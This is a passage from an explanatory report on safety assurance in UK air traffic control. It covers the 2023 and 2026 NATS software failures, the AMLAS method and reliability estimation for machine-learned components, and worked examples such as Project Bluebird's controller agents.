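A much cruder calculation than any of the twelve shows how this can happen. Suppose the case for the radar display has ten pieces of evidence, and the engineers are 95% confident in each. If they average the figures, the answer is 95%. If they multiply them, because all ten must hold and they treat them as independent, it is

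0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If they then split each piece into two and give both halves 95%, the answer falls to 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, although nothing about the display has changed. Now suppose the callsign test fails outright, so that the confidence in that piece is zero. The average only drops to

(9 × 0.95 + 0) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.86,

which still looks respectable for a display that swaps callsigns. Multiplying gives zero, which is right in this case, but that method is at the mercy of how finely the author divided the evidence.

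This criticism doesn't apply to the 95% confidence in a failure-free test, which is calculated from the number of hours run and a stated assumption about how failures arrive, whereas the 95% here is an engineer's opinion. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether a critical system may go into service. Bloomfield and Rushby also hold that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement. The CAA's 100-point scheme for standard equipment doesn't produce a probability, but its total can similarly hide which piece of evidence is missing.

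### The flight-planning failure of August 2023

NATS, which controls aircraft en route over the UK, has a mature safety management system, and its software supplier Frequentis Comsoft rated its approach to safety assurance among the most robust of its many customers. Its flight-planning software nevertheless shut down on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday. The software, called FPRSA-R, converts flight plans from EUROCONTROL into a form that NATS's main flight data system can read. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by an independent panel, gives the sequence:

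1. An airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. EUROCONTROL's computer added extra waypoints, which are named points along the route, and sent the plan on.
2. FPRSA-R searched for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan.
3. The third candidate was Deauville in France, code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
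4. The aircraft now appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, so that no wrong data would reach controllers.
5. The backup received the same plan, ran the same software and did the same thing.

The sequence took about 20 seconds. Staff then had to type in flight plans by hand at about 60 an hour, whereas the software typically processed 700 to 800 in a busy hour and about 900 at peak periods. NATS restricted traffic until the evening. The CAA estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

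This was a loss of service. In its own final report, NATS analysed radar data, flight data, safety reports and collision-warning records from 08:32 to 17:00 and found no flight safety event caused by the failure. The panel agreed that nobody had reported one. If the safety case claimed that aircraft would stay safe when FPRSA-R stopped, the day's events supported that claim, but one day without an incident is weak evidence about rare accidents.

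The software assurance did much worse. NATS had written a guide that described how to handle duplicate waypoints, and the supplier used it to produce the detailed requirements, but the programmers left this logic out. According to NATS, not all the steps in the guide had become formal requirements, and the tests concentrated on the final output for large numbers of past and simulated flight plans. In SW 01's terms, this looks like a traceability failure that the tests did not reveal.

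NATS argued that the flight from Los Angeles had a unique combination of six features that nobody could reasonably have predicted. Its report's only recommendation about testing was to keep applying its existing methods well. The CAA panel was not satisfied and recommended a review of NATS's software assurance. The panel seems right, because a reviewer who compared the code with the guide, rule by rule, would have found a rule that the code did not implement, without having to predict the flight.

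NATS and the supplier also pointed out that FPRSA-R had processed over 15 million plans without meeting this problem. It had been in service for just under five years. By the usual statistical calculation, five years without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that shutdowns happen less than about once every 20 months.

The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds but identical software, so one software fault could affect both. This is a real example of the common fault that the approach unit has to consider for its callsign check. NATS told the CAA panel that the backup was mainly for hardware failures. It said that, because of the cost, it uses different software in primary and backup systems only where safety matters most, as in radar and radio.

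The CAA had not audited any of the upgrades to FPRSA-R, largely because the changes were small and a failure would have little effect on safety. The panel accepted that events had confirmed this judgement, but still recommended that the CAA consider the loss of airspace capacity when choosing which systems to audit. By December 2025, the CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) listed the reviews of software assurance and software diversity as complete. The CAA (2026) closed the last two of the panel's 34 recommendations in June 2026.

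### The failure of 8 September 2026

Less than three months later NATS had another major failure, this time in its main flight data system, the National Airspace System (NAS). NATS's preliminary report (2026) attributed the failure to "a legacy and previously unknown software defect" and a very specific combination of events. NAS was processing a manual request for an aircraft's identification code when a higher-priority task interrupted it. The first task did not restart correctly, and later updates used the corrupted data (Eastern Eye, *How did a software glitch lasting milliseconds ground thousands of flights?*).

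The control system for upper airspace over England and Wales then disconnected from NAS, as designed, to contain the error. Controllers lost some live flight data and had to hand aircraft over to neighbouring units manually. They could still talk to every aircraft and see it on radar. NATS handled 6,094 flights that day, compared with a forecast of about 8,000. It counted more than 2,000 flights as delayed, cancelled or diverted, which some newspapers reported as 2,000 cancellations. The Cyber Monitoring Centre later put the cost to the UK economy at about £33 million, according to *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* (Muncaster, 2026).

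If the second request had arrived one millisecond earlier or later, nothing would have gone wrong, according to the passage of NATS's report quoted in Cyprus Mail's *UK air traffic control outage caused by ‘software defect’* (2026). A defect like this can stay hidden for years. Suppose, with invented figures, that controllers make 20 manual code requests a day and NAS receives 2,000 high-priority tasks a day, all at random times. A day has 86.4 million milliseconds, so the expected number of coincidences is

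20 × 2,000 ÷ 86,400,000 ≈ 0.0005 per day,

or about one every six years. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it. Analysis of the design might not, since SW 01's guidance describes a simple arrangement in which each program finishes before the next one starts, and that would have ruled out this kind of interruption. Whether so old and busy a system could work that way is another matter.

The age of NAS may also point to a gap in the regime. A provider writes a change safety case only when it changes something, so unchanged code may go decades without a new safety argument. NATS has not published what assurance it had for the defective part, though it may have had some. But people also thought the Nimrod was safe because of its long record of good service. NATS plans to replace both NAS and FPRSA-R, but the CAA panel says the date has slipped from 2015 to 2030.

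Neither failure counts against safety cases, because in both the equipment stopped passing on suspect data, controllers switched to slower methods, and NATS reduced traffic until they could cope. Regulation 2017/373 requires an argument that a change is safe, and that argument can be right even when a failure strands hundreds of thousands of passengers. A provider could write a separate assurance case for continuity of service.

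The failures are not strong evidence for safety cases either. Assurance missed a serious defect in 2023 and apparently again in 2026, and the same methods are needed to find defects with worse effects than delay. Loss of service can also create risk, because controllers have more to do by hand. NATS told the 2023 panel that entering far more data manually would lead to an unacceptable rate of errors.

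So far, only NATS has said that aircraft stayed safe during the September 2026 outage. The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, wants to know why nobody found the defect before it caused disruption, and has ordered an independent review by the CAA. The first report is due by the end of January 2027 and the final one by 8 March, according to EconoTimes' *Guardian Reports NATS Chief Joked About Unpopularity as CAA Reviews September Outage* (2026).

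## What has to change in the argument when a component is learned from data?

Unlike NATS's flight-planning software, the runway camera program has no written rules that a reviewer could check against a guide. Suppose an airport wants to use the program to warn tower controllers when an aircraft is on the runway and another is about to land. The airport still has to argue that this is safe, but several of the usual steps no longer work.

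### What an argument can and cannot add

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety cases suit machine learning because the field has no established safety practice and its designs vary widely. A developer who follows a mature standard can rely partly on the experience behind it. Without such a standard, the developer has to explain why the chosen tests, on the chosen data, are enough. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) see a similar trend across new technologies. Standards such as UL 4600 and the British PAS 1881, both for autonomous vehicles, set high-level objectives and let developers choose how to show that they have met them.

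Suppose the camera's supplier reports that the program found the aircraft in 98% of 10,000 test pictures. To turn this into an argument, the airport has to add that the pictures resemble those from its own runway, that the labels are right and that 98% is enough. If all the pictures came from Arizona, the figure is evidence about performance in sunny weather but almost none about performance in fog in Norwich, and this gap is easy to miss in a test report.

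An argument cannot supply missing evidence. If nobody knows how to show that the test pictures cover everything the camera will encounter, stating the claim in a diagram doesn't show it either. The CAA made the same point about ordinary equipment in 2010, when it said that a provider that presents only the argument diagrams has not satisfied SW 01, because it also needs evidence specific to how it will use the equipment. The risk of presenting an argument without enough evidence is probably greater with machine learning, since argument templates are already available but much of the evidence is not. A diagram that looks complete could also reinforce the confirmation bias that Leveson warns about.

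Both sides seem right. An explicit argument helps to show which claims lack support, but it isn't evidence for them. It is therefore useful only if the airport or the regulator is willing to wait when a claim lacks support. People agree much more on the format of the argument than on what should go in it. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* describes assurance cases as the "emerging consensus" for systems that contain machine learning, but concedes that there is no commonly accepted way to certify such systems.

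### Where SW 01's five objectives strain

The CAA lists the 2019 amendment of CAP 670, which includes SW 01, as current. The objectives in SW 01 fit software that people specify and then program. The comparison below is an interpretation, not CAA guidance, except where it names a source.

The first part of the argument affected is the claim that the requirements are valid. "Mark every aircraft on the runway" leaves it unclear whether to mark a hovering helicopter, an airliner with only its nose over the edge, or a light aircraft half hidden by a snowplough. In programmed software, an engineer would write down an answer for each case and a reviewer could check it, but when the component is learned, the answers are in the labels, and some of them are accidental. Paterson and colleagues treat the data as an encoding of the component's specification, so the validity argument has to cover the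 labelled pictures too. Written labelling rules would help, as would measuring how often two people label the same picture differently. But developers usually use machine learning because nobody can write the full specification, so part of the intent will remain unwritten.

Where failures could be serious, SW 01's guidance relies mainly on analysis to show that requirements are satisfied, because analysis covers the cases between those tested. For example, if a program sounds an alarm when an aircraft is less than two miles away, an engineer can read the comparison in the code, test it at 1.9 and 2.1 miles, and be fairly sure about every other distance. The engineer can't infer a neural network's answer for one picture from its answers for two others in this way. The network can even change its answer when a picture is altered too slightly to matter to a person. Engineers call the altered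 picture an adversarial example.

Mathematical proofs can rule out some of these failures, but according to Paterson and colleagues the techniques do not yet work on networks as large as those in many industrial products. Developers therefore have to rely on a finite set of test pictures, even though the range of possible scenes is open-ended and a single high-definition colour picture consists of over six million numbers.

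Traceability becomes too easy to satisfy. SW 01 and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC and GM to Part-ATS* (2019) both let developers stop tracing a requirement at the level of design where they show that the software meets it. For the camera program that level is the whole trained network, because nobody can point to the weights that detect light aircraft. The trace therefore has only one step, and the reviewer learns nothing from it. Nobody can tell which requirement a given weight serves either, so an unwanted function is hard to find. The program might recognise airliners by the airline's colours and miss a newly painted one. Tracing each requirement to the training and test pictures that cover it would be more useful.

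SW 01's guidance suggests achieving non-interference by giving each program its own area of memory. A neural network has no such separation between tasks. If the supplier also trains the camera program to read registration numbers, training for both tasks adjusts the same weights, so improving its reading may make detection worse.

Separate networks can also fail together if they share training data, even if they run on separate computers and their code was written separately. Suppose the airport buys a second program as a check, and each program misses one aircraft in 100. If the misses were independent, both programs would miss the same aircraft once in 10,000. But suppose both suppliers trained on the same pictures, none of which shows an aircraft in snow, and half of each program's misses are aircraft in snow that both miss. Then both programs miss the same aircraft about once in 200,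 which is 50 times as often.

Under the repealed European regulation of 2008 on air traffic software, components that a provider could not show to be independent took the assurance level of the most critical one (annex *Requirements applying to the software assurance level referred to in Article 4(2)*). An assessor could still ask which data the two programs share.

Retraining a program makes configuration consistency harder to show. When a programmer corrects one line of the radar display's code, engineers can often argue that everything else behaves as before, but retraining can change every weight. Suppose the old camera program misses 30 of 1,000 test aircraft and the retrained one misses 20. Of those 20, 12 may be aircraft that the old program found, and all 12 may be gliders. The supplier therefore has to run all the tests again.

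Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same pictures produce different programs. A useful configuration record therefore has to include the pictures, labels and training settings as well as the final weights.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety argument for an ML component. Engineers follow it alongside development and can return to an earlier stage if a later one gives a bad result. Each stage has an argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation with blanks for the project's details. The method is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before going into service. Its developers say they are not primarily concerned with large language models.

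Paterson and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS on a program that detects stop signs from a self-driving car. The table applies the same stages to the runway camera:

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The program meets the safety requirements allocated to it, at this runway | Descriptions of the runway, the warning system and the program's role in it |
| Safety requirements | The program's measurable targets capture those safety requirements | Expert review, or a simulation of a program that only just meets the targets |
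| Data management | The pictures are sufficient for training and testing | Data requirements with reasons, a collection log, checks on the finished sets |
| Model learning | The developers chose and trained the program in a suitable way | Development log, results on internal test pictures |
| Model verification | The program meets its targets on pictures that played no part in development | Independent tests, and proofs where these are feasible |
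| Deployment | The installed program still meets the safety requirements | Hardware checks, integration tests, a monitoring plan |

In scoping, the engineers work out how good the component has to be. For the car, Paterson and colleagues start from a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Because the camera takes many frames of each sign, the program can miss the sign in some frames. They conclude that the program must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames once the car is within 80 metres.

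The airport can reason in the same way. Suppose its camera takes one picture a second, and the warning sounds if the program finds an aircraft in at least three of five successive pictures. If the program detects 95% of aircraft in single pictures, the chance of no warning is the chance of three or more misses in five:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about one in 860. The doubt is whether the misses are independent. A program that misses a grey aircraft in fog will probably miss it again a second later, because the picture has hardly changed. In the worst case, one aircraft in 20 produces no warning, which is 43 times as many.

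The tolerable number of misses is also uncertain. Paterson and colleagues suggest a comparison with a careful and competent human driver, but an airport may have no good record of how often controllers fail to notice an aircraft on the runway. The hazard analysis comes from outside AMLAS. In the scoping pattern, the claim that the analysis identified the right safety requirements is an assumption, so somebody else has to support it.

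The next stage turns those safety requirements into performance and robustness targets for the program. For the stop signs, the performance target is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the box the program draws around each sign. For robustness, the engineers require the same score across ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.

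One score can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose, using a simple detection rate, the camera program finds 4,752 of 4,800 airliners but only 80 of 200 light aircraft. Overall it has found

4,832 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 97%,

which meets a target of 95%, although it misses most light aircraft. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold is rarely enough for safety, so it is odd that their example uses one. The box is a further problem. The score compares its overlap with the box that a person drew, whereas the safety requirement is in metres, and a few pixels cover much more ground at the far end of a runway than at the near end.

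In data management, developers have to justify four properties of the data:

- relevance, meaning that the pictures resemble those the component will receive;
- completeness, meaning that they cover the required conditions;
- accuracy, which includes correct labels;
- balance, meaning that there are enough examples of each kind of object.

Completeness soon requires a large number of pictures. The conditions in the stop-sign example have three or four settings each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Some of them cannot occur, but with 100 pictures of each the team would need up to 172,800. The developers in the example do not have enough pictures of heavy rain, so they add artificial ones. An airport that did the same would have to show that artificial rain is as hard for the program as real rain.

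Balanced data can be misleading too. In Paterson and colleagues' example, developers have too few examples of signs warning of particular wild animals, so they merge them into one class. If the airport merged gliders, helicopters and microlights into "other aircraft", the numbers would look better, but nobody would notice if the program never found gliders.

During model learning, the developers train many candidate programs and record why they chose the type of network, the training method and the final candidate. The typical doubt is that the chosen candidate scored best by luck. If 20 candidates each have a true detection rate of 95%, make independent errors and are all tested on the same 1,000 pictures, the best will score about 96.3% by chance alone. Under AMLAS, the team guards against this by keeping a separate set of verification pictures that the developers must not use.

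Whoever collects the verification pictures should look for difficult ones that could make the program fail. For the stop signs, the testers combine fog, low light and obstruction. They also represent fog by a single number for its strength and use a tool called DeepCert to prove that fog below a certain strength does not make the program misclassify any picture in the set. The proof does not extend to other pictures, and real fog is patchier than the fog in this model. Paterson and colleagues accept that mathematically convenient changes to a picture can lose the real-world meaning that matters for safety.

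At deployment, the program often moves to a smaller computer that stores its weights less precisely, so the engineers repeat the verification tests there. They also have to plan how to monitor the program, which is harder than monitoring the radar display because a camera program that misses an aircraft gives no sign of it. The airport would need another source of information, such as ground radar, to detect the miss.

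Monitoring can also reveal new hazards. When developers applied AMLAS to software that helps diagnose prostate cancer, they discovered after deployment that the software could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the tissue. The camera program might similarly mark only the nose of an airliner, which would lead the warning system to treat the rest of the runway as clear.

Engineers have also applied AMLAS to a sepsis treatment system, automatic braking for pedestrians and a wildfire alert system. These studies, some of them from outside the York team, show that people can follow the method in quite different fields, but not that components assured this way fail less often. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating AMLAS through case studies, and they list how to choose precise metrics and how to justify data requirements as open questions.

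### Weighting failures by how often they will occur

Deliberately difficult pictures are good for finding faults, but the pass rate is a poor guide to how often the program will fail in use. The testers, not the weather, decided how many pictures would be foggy. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, propose a way to correct for this. It applies to classifiers, which sort each input into one of several classes, so assume that the camera program only decides whether the runway is clear or occupied. The method has four steps:

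1. Divide all possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct answer.
2. Estimate the probability that the next input in service will fall into each cell. Together, these probabilities are the operational profile.
3. Test random inputs from each cell to estimate how often the program gets them wrong.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the results.

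If *p* is a cell's probability in use, *f* is the probability of a wrong answer within it, and there are *m* cells, then

probability of a wrong answer = *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + … + *p*ₘ*f*ₘ.

Three large cells with invented figures are enough to show how this works, although real cells would be far smaller. The last two columns show what happens if the airport starts to handle many more flights on winter mornings:

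| Cell | *f* | *p* today | *p* × *f* today | *p* in winter | *p* × *f* in winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.0008 | 0.60 | 0.0006 |
| Darkness | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.0018 | 0.30 | 0.0030 |
| Fog | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0040 | 0.10 | 0.0200 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.0066 | 1.00 | 0.0236 |

Today the program is wrong about one picture in 150. In winter, with the same weights, it is wrong about one in 42. A supplier that tested equal numbers of pictures from each cell would report an error rate of 7%, which is too high for both seasons.

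At one picture a second, today's figure means about 24 wrong answers an hour. The rule of three pictures in five will filter out nearly all of them if they are scattered, but not if they come in a row during one foggy landing. The total also counts a false alarm and a missed aircraft equally. Zhao and colleagues allow for separate estimates of different kinds of error, which the airport would need.

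Fog accounts for 2% of today's pictures and about 60% of the errors, so it deserves most of the effort. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) warns that testers who ignore the operational profile are likely to waste their budget on failures that are unrealistic or very rare in use. This is good advice for improving average reliability, but for safety, a rare picture that could lead to a collision may deserve more attention than a common one that leads to a false alarm.

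The winter example is a case of distribution shift, in which the inputs in service come to differ from those the developers used. It is the easiest kind to handle, because only the mix of inputs has changed, so the airport can repeat the sum with new values of *p*. If the camera's lens gets dirty, the values of *f* change instead, and the old test results no longer apply.

Inputs that belong to none of the tested cells are worse still. Suppose 1% of pictures show snow, which nobody tested. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a cautious assessor could count every untested input as a failure. The estimate would then be

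0.99 × 0.0066 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.017,

so a small amount of untested snow would more than double it.

### How far to trust the estimate

Zhao and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. The closest points from different classes were 0.004013 apart, so they divided the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004. The program got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong, but the method estimated an error probability of 0.49%.

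That gap should worry a reviewer. The method assumes that the data is representative of real use. If it is, the two figures estimate the same thing and should be close unless the test set was small. One possible reason for the gap is how the researchers handled cells with no labelled data. They took the program's own majority answer in each of these cells as the correct one, so a cell where the program is always wrong counts as one where it is always right. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the program does very badly in some regions.

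The confidence bound has a problem as well. The paper gives 0.4899% as the upper bound at 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate. But it also gives a variance of 0.000004, and with the paper's own formula the bound should be

0.004891 + 1.96 × √0.000004 ≈ 0.0088,

or 0.88%. The published bound makes sense only if the figure labelled as the variance is really the standard deviation.

Pictures are much harder than points in a square. Even a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels consists of 784 numbers, and splitting the range of each into just two halves gives about 10²³⁶ cells. For two standard picture collections, Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed each picture to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the most heavily used cells:

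| | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Cells tested | 170,000 | 23,000 |
| Ordinary test error | 2.4% | 8.5% |
| Average over cells, ignoring use | 10.7% | 23.8% |
| Estimate weighted by use | 3.7% | 23.4% |

At the speeds in the paper, testing the cells one after another would take about 20 hours for the digits and 43 for the photographs. The estimates have no confidence bounds. They also don't describe a system in use, because the weights reflect only which pictures are common in the collection. Weighting can still matter a lot, since it cut the figure for the digits by about two-thirds in this experiment.

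*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, a longer paper by an overlapping team, makes the method more practical. The researchers draw a random sample of small regions, weight each by how common it is, and calculate a confidence bound that accounts for the sampling but not for errors in the estimates for individual regions. They tested this on a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects and a real wheeled robot that recognises five signs.

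They also trained the programs on deliberately disturbed pictures. This made the underwater vehicle's program more reliable, but on the wheeled robot average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. The method covers only classification. The team left an object's position, the time taken to detect it and how it moves for future work, and a runway warning system depends on at least the first two.

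To handle distribution shift, the same paper suggests re-estimating the operational profile from pictures taken in service and using software to detect sudden changes. The assurance case would then change with the estimates. Re-estimating the profile takes fairly little work because the pictures need no labels. An airport could, for example, count its foggy pictures every month.

Checking the error rates takes more work. To show with 95% confidence that the program is still wrong about fewer than one daylight picture in 1,000, someone would have to check its answers on about 3,000 such pictures and find no mistakes. The pictures would have to come from many different days, because those taken a second apart would hardly count as separate tests. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still listed as an open question what monitoring is needed to keep such evidence valid throughout a component's life.

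## What have worked aviation examples shown?

The runway camera is an invented example, but researchers have worked through parts of the assurance argument for systems specified in more detail. Three recent efforts cover an alert for taxiing aircraft, agents that control air traffic, and a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision, none of which is in service.

### A warning about No Entry signs

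Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works out how accurate the neural network must be in an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A camera films the view ahead, and the network detects the No Entry signs that mark restricted parts of an airport. When the system confirms a sign, it alerts the pilots and can also brake. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, adapted the design from a 2024 study by Dmitriev and colleagues and corrected its risk analysis.

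The hazard is that the system gives no alert while a distracted crew taxis towards a sign. The aircraft might then enter a one-way taxiway from the wrong end, or cross onto a road. Pilots are supposed to see the signs for themselves, so the alert is an extra layer of protection and its failure counts as "minor". Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration allows up to 10⁻³ minor failures per flight hour. The analysis does not cover automatic braking.

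Engineers do not normally give software a failure probability. They follow a process standard such as DO-178C, and only hardware gets a numerical target. Pai argues that a learned component can have one too. A frozen network always gives the same answer to the same picture, so chance comes in through the pictures it happens to receive. Zhao and colleagues use the same idea to work upwards from test results, while Pai works downwards from the tolerable failure rate:

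1. The alert may malfunction at most 10⁻³ times per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, which is a diagram of the failures that could cause the hazard, gives missed signs a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Flights last four hours on average, so this is a tenth of what the whole alert is allowed.
3. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. (Pai states this limit per taxi operation, but after the halving it makes more sense as a limit per sign.)
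4. The network examines 12 pictures as the aircraft approaches. The system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so the alert fails if the network misses it in 7 or more.
5. If the network misses the sign in each picture with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

P(no alert) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12.

6. This reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124, which becomes the highest acceptable true miss rate. To leave a margin, Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in tests. At 0.1 the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

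The last step is to decide how many test pictures are enough. The test result must not be so far from the truth that a network scoring 0.1 really misses more than 0.124. Pai halves that gap of 0.024 for safety, which leaves a tolerance *ε* of 0.012, and accepts a chance *δ* of one in 1,000 that the test is off by more. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of samples:

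*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) ÷ (2*ε*²) = ln(2,000) ÷ (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393.

The choice of formula affects the result. Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution, which is only an approximation here, and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with 5 detections out of 12. Pai's formula gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ for those figures, which is twice the limit.

One of Pai's requirements caps the share of missed pictures in a sequence at 0.187, which allows two misses in 12 pictures. This is odd because the system can tolerate six misses, and a network that exactly meets the target miss rate of 0.1 would exceed the cap for about one sign in nine.

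### Twelve pictures in about a second

The fifth step is the weakest, because successive pictures are no more independent here than they were for the runway camera. The system has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away, while the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second). The pilot's three-second reaction uses 46 metres and braking another 20, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 pictures.

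Pai accepts that misses in successive pictures are not independent, but says the assumption serves only to set the requirements. Engineers would have to check those requirements with realistic sequences of pictures. This is a fair answer as long as they test whole sequences and not just the miss rate per picture. Suppose glare causes the network to miss in every picture throughout one approach in 1,000. The miss rate per picture rises by only about 0.001, which no one would notice, but the alert fails at least five times as often as the limit allows.

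Checking the limit directly with 95% confidence would take 3 ÷ (2 × 10⁻⁴) = 15,000 varied approaches to a sign, all without a failure. At two signs per flight, that is 7,500 flights.

The analysis also assumes that the camera works perfectly and that nothing else in view looks like a No Entry sign. It leaves out false alarms, and Pai concedes that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. Above all, the study sets targets for a network but does not test one.

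### Grading software like a trainee controller

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is developing software agents that issue instructions to aircraft. The researchers test them in BluebirdDT, a digital twin that simulates UK airspace. The hazard is an instruction that puts two aircraft on conflicting paths. Researchers can score an agent on how often this happens, but Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that simple scores miss much of what makes air traffic control safe.

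The researchers therefore adapted the five-month course that new NATS trainees take into one called Machine Basic Training. The course content derives from UK regulations on controller training. Over the course of a year, working controllers and instructors helped decide which of its objectives a machine should meet. The agents have about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, and the researchers keep the exam exercises hidden.

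The exam consists of three 30-minute simulations. An instructor watches every run and writes a report, grading each area of competence on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then considers the reports together and marks each area "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory". A candidate has to be satisfactory in all of them. Human trainees are assessed in six areas, but the agents in only four, because the researchers left out communication and human factors.

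Two agents have taken the exam, and neither learned its behaviour from data. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for the best set of flight paths. In the table, "pass" means a satisfactory mark and "fail" means an unsatisfactory one.

| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
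| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Both agents failed on safety even though the assessors found that they had kept aircraft the required 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A program that only counted losses of separation would have given both full marks. But trainees also learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no more, for instance because the radio fails. Hawk's assessor noted six cases where Hawk had not ensured this, and one unsafe instruction.

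Hawk's improvement is encouraging but hard to interpret. Its developers read detailed reports on the first round before changing its rules. The paper describes only three exam exercises, so the second round probably used the same ones, and some of the gain may not carry over to new traffic.

The grading seems reasonably sound. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some performed by humans and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings, and they were as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring humans. The researchers also replayed trainees' instructions in BluebirdDT and compared the flight paths with those from the college's simulator. In the worst of the three exercises, 92% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 miles and 500 feet of the original path. The researchers manually checked the aircraft that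 strayed further.

Passing the course, which is the first stage of a controller's training, would still mean less for an agent than for a person. Examiners can assume that a person who handles three hard exercises sensibly will not do something bizarre in the fourth, but they have no such reason to trust a neural network.

### The operational trial is hypothetical

The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform, an online tool for building assurance cases, has a case study called *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*. It covers a third Bluebird agent, which does learn. The agent exists only in simulation, but the case study describes a hypothetical trial, a "plausible near-future scenario", in which it advises a controller in one live sector of the London Area Control Centre. The controller can accept, change or reject each suggestion.

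The case study also describes the agent as having completed Machine Basic Training, but this is not established. The published results include only Hawk and Falcon, neither of which passed, and the case study later raises the question of whether the learning agent should take the same assessment.

The top claim is that controllers, developers and regulators can each understand the agent's behaviour well enough for their own purposes. The case study suggests four ways to argue this:

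- show how each part of the agent's training reward shapes its behaviour;
- show that explanations help controllers and do not distract them;
- find out where the agent works well, and monitor for traffic outside those limits;
- show that named people are responsible for oversight and can stop the trial.

One form of evidence would be a contrastive explanation, such as "the agent turned aircraft A because B was closing, and would not have done so if B had been five miles further away". Forms of evidence like this are suggestions, and somebody else would have to complete the assurance case. They also concern explainability rather than safety, and an agent could explain every instruction clearly and still give dangerous ones.

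The first suggestion would be useful here, because the details of the reward have been published in Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*. At each six-second step, the agent loses points according to how close it expects two aircraft to pass. If they are now *d* miles apart and will come within *s* miles of each other, the safety term is

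2 × (*d*/150 − 1) × e^(−(*s*/5)²).

For two aircraft 30 miles apart that will pass at 4 miles, which breaks the 5-mile rule, the safety penalty is 0.84 points. The penalty for an aircraft 10 miles off its route, at the edge of its airway, is 0.94 points. So the agent is penalised slightly more for a large detour than for a future loss of separation, although the safety penalty grows as the aircraft get closer. Experienced controllers are the people to judge whether that is the right priority, and they can do so without understanding the network.

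In the main safety test, the agent controlled two aircraft at the same height in an artificial sector and could only turn them left or right. It chose turns of ten degrees, and the software combined repeated turns into one instruction, as a controller would. In 100 half-hour runs there was one loss of separation, while an agent that had to choose from a longer list of larger turns had nine. The first agent still gave an average of 81 instructions per run, or one every 22 seconds, which is a high rate for two aircraft.

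### Defining the conditions for a collision avoidance system

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of an imminent collision and tell them how to avoid it. The advice comes from a precomputed table so large that it is hard to store on certified aircraft computers. A neural network can approximate the table in much less memory, but an error could send one aircraft towards the other. One remedy, called a "safety net", combines the network with a small lookup table so that together they give the original advice.

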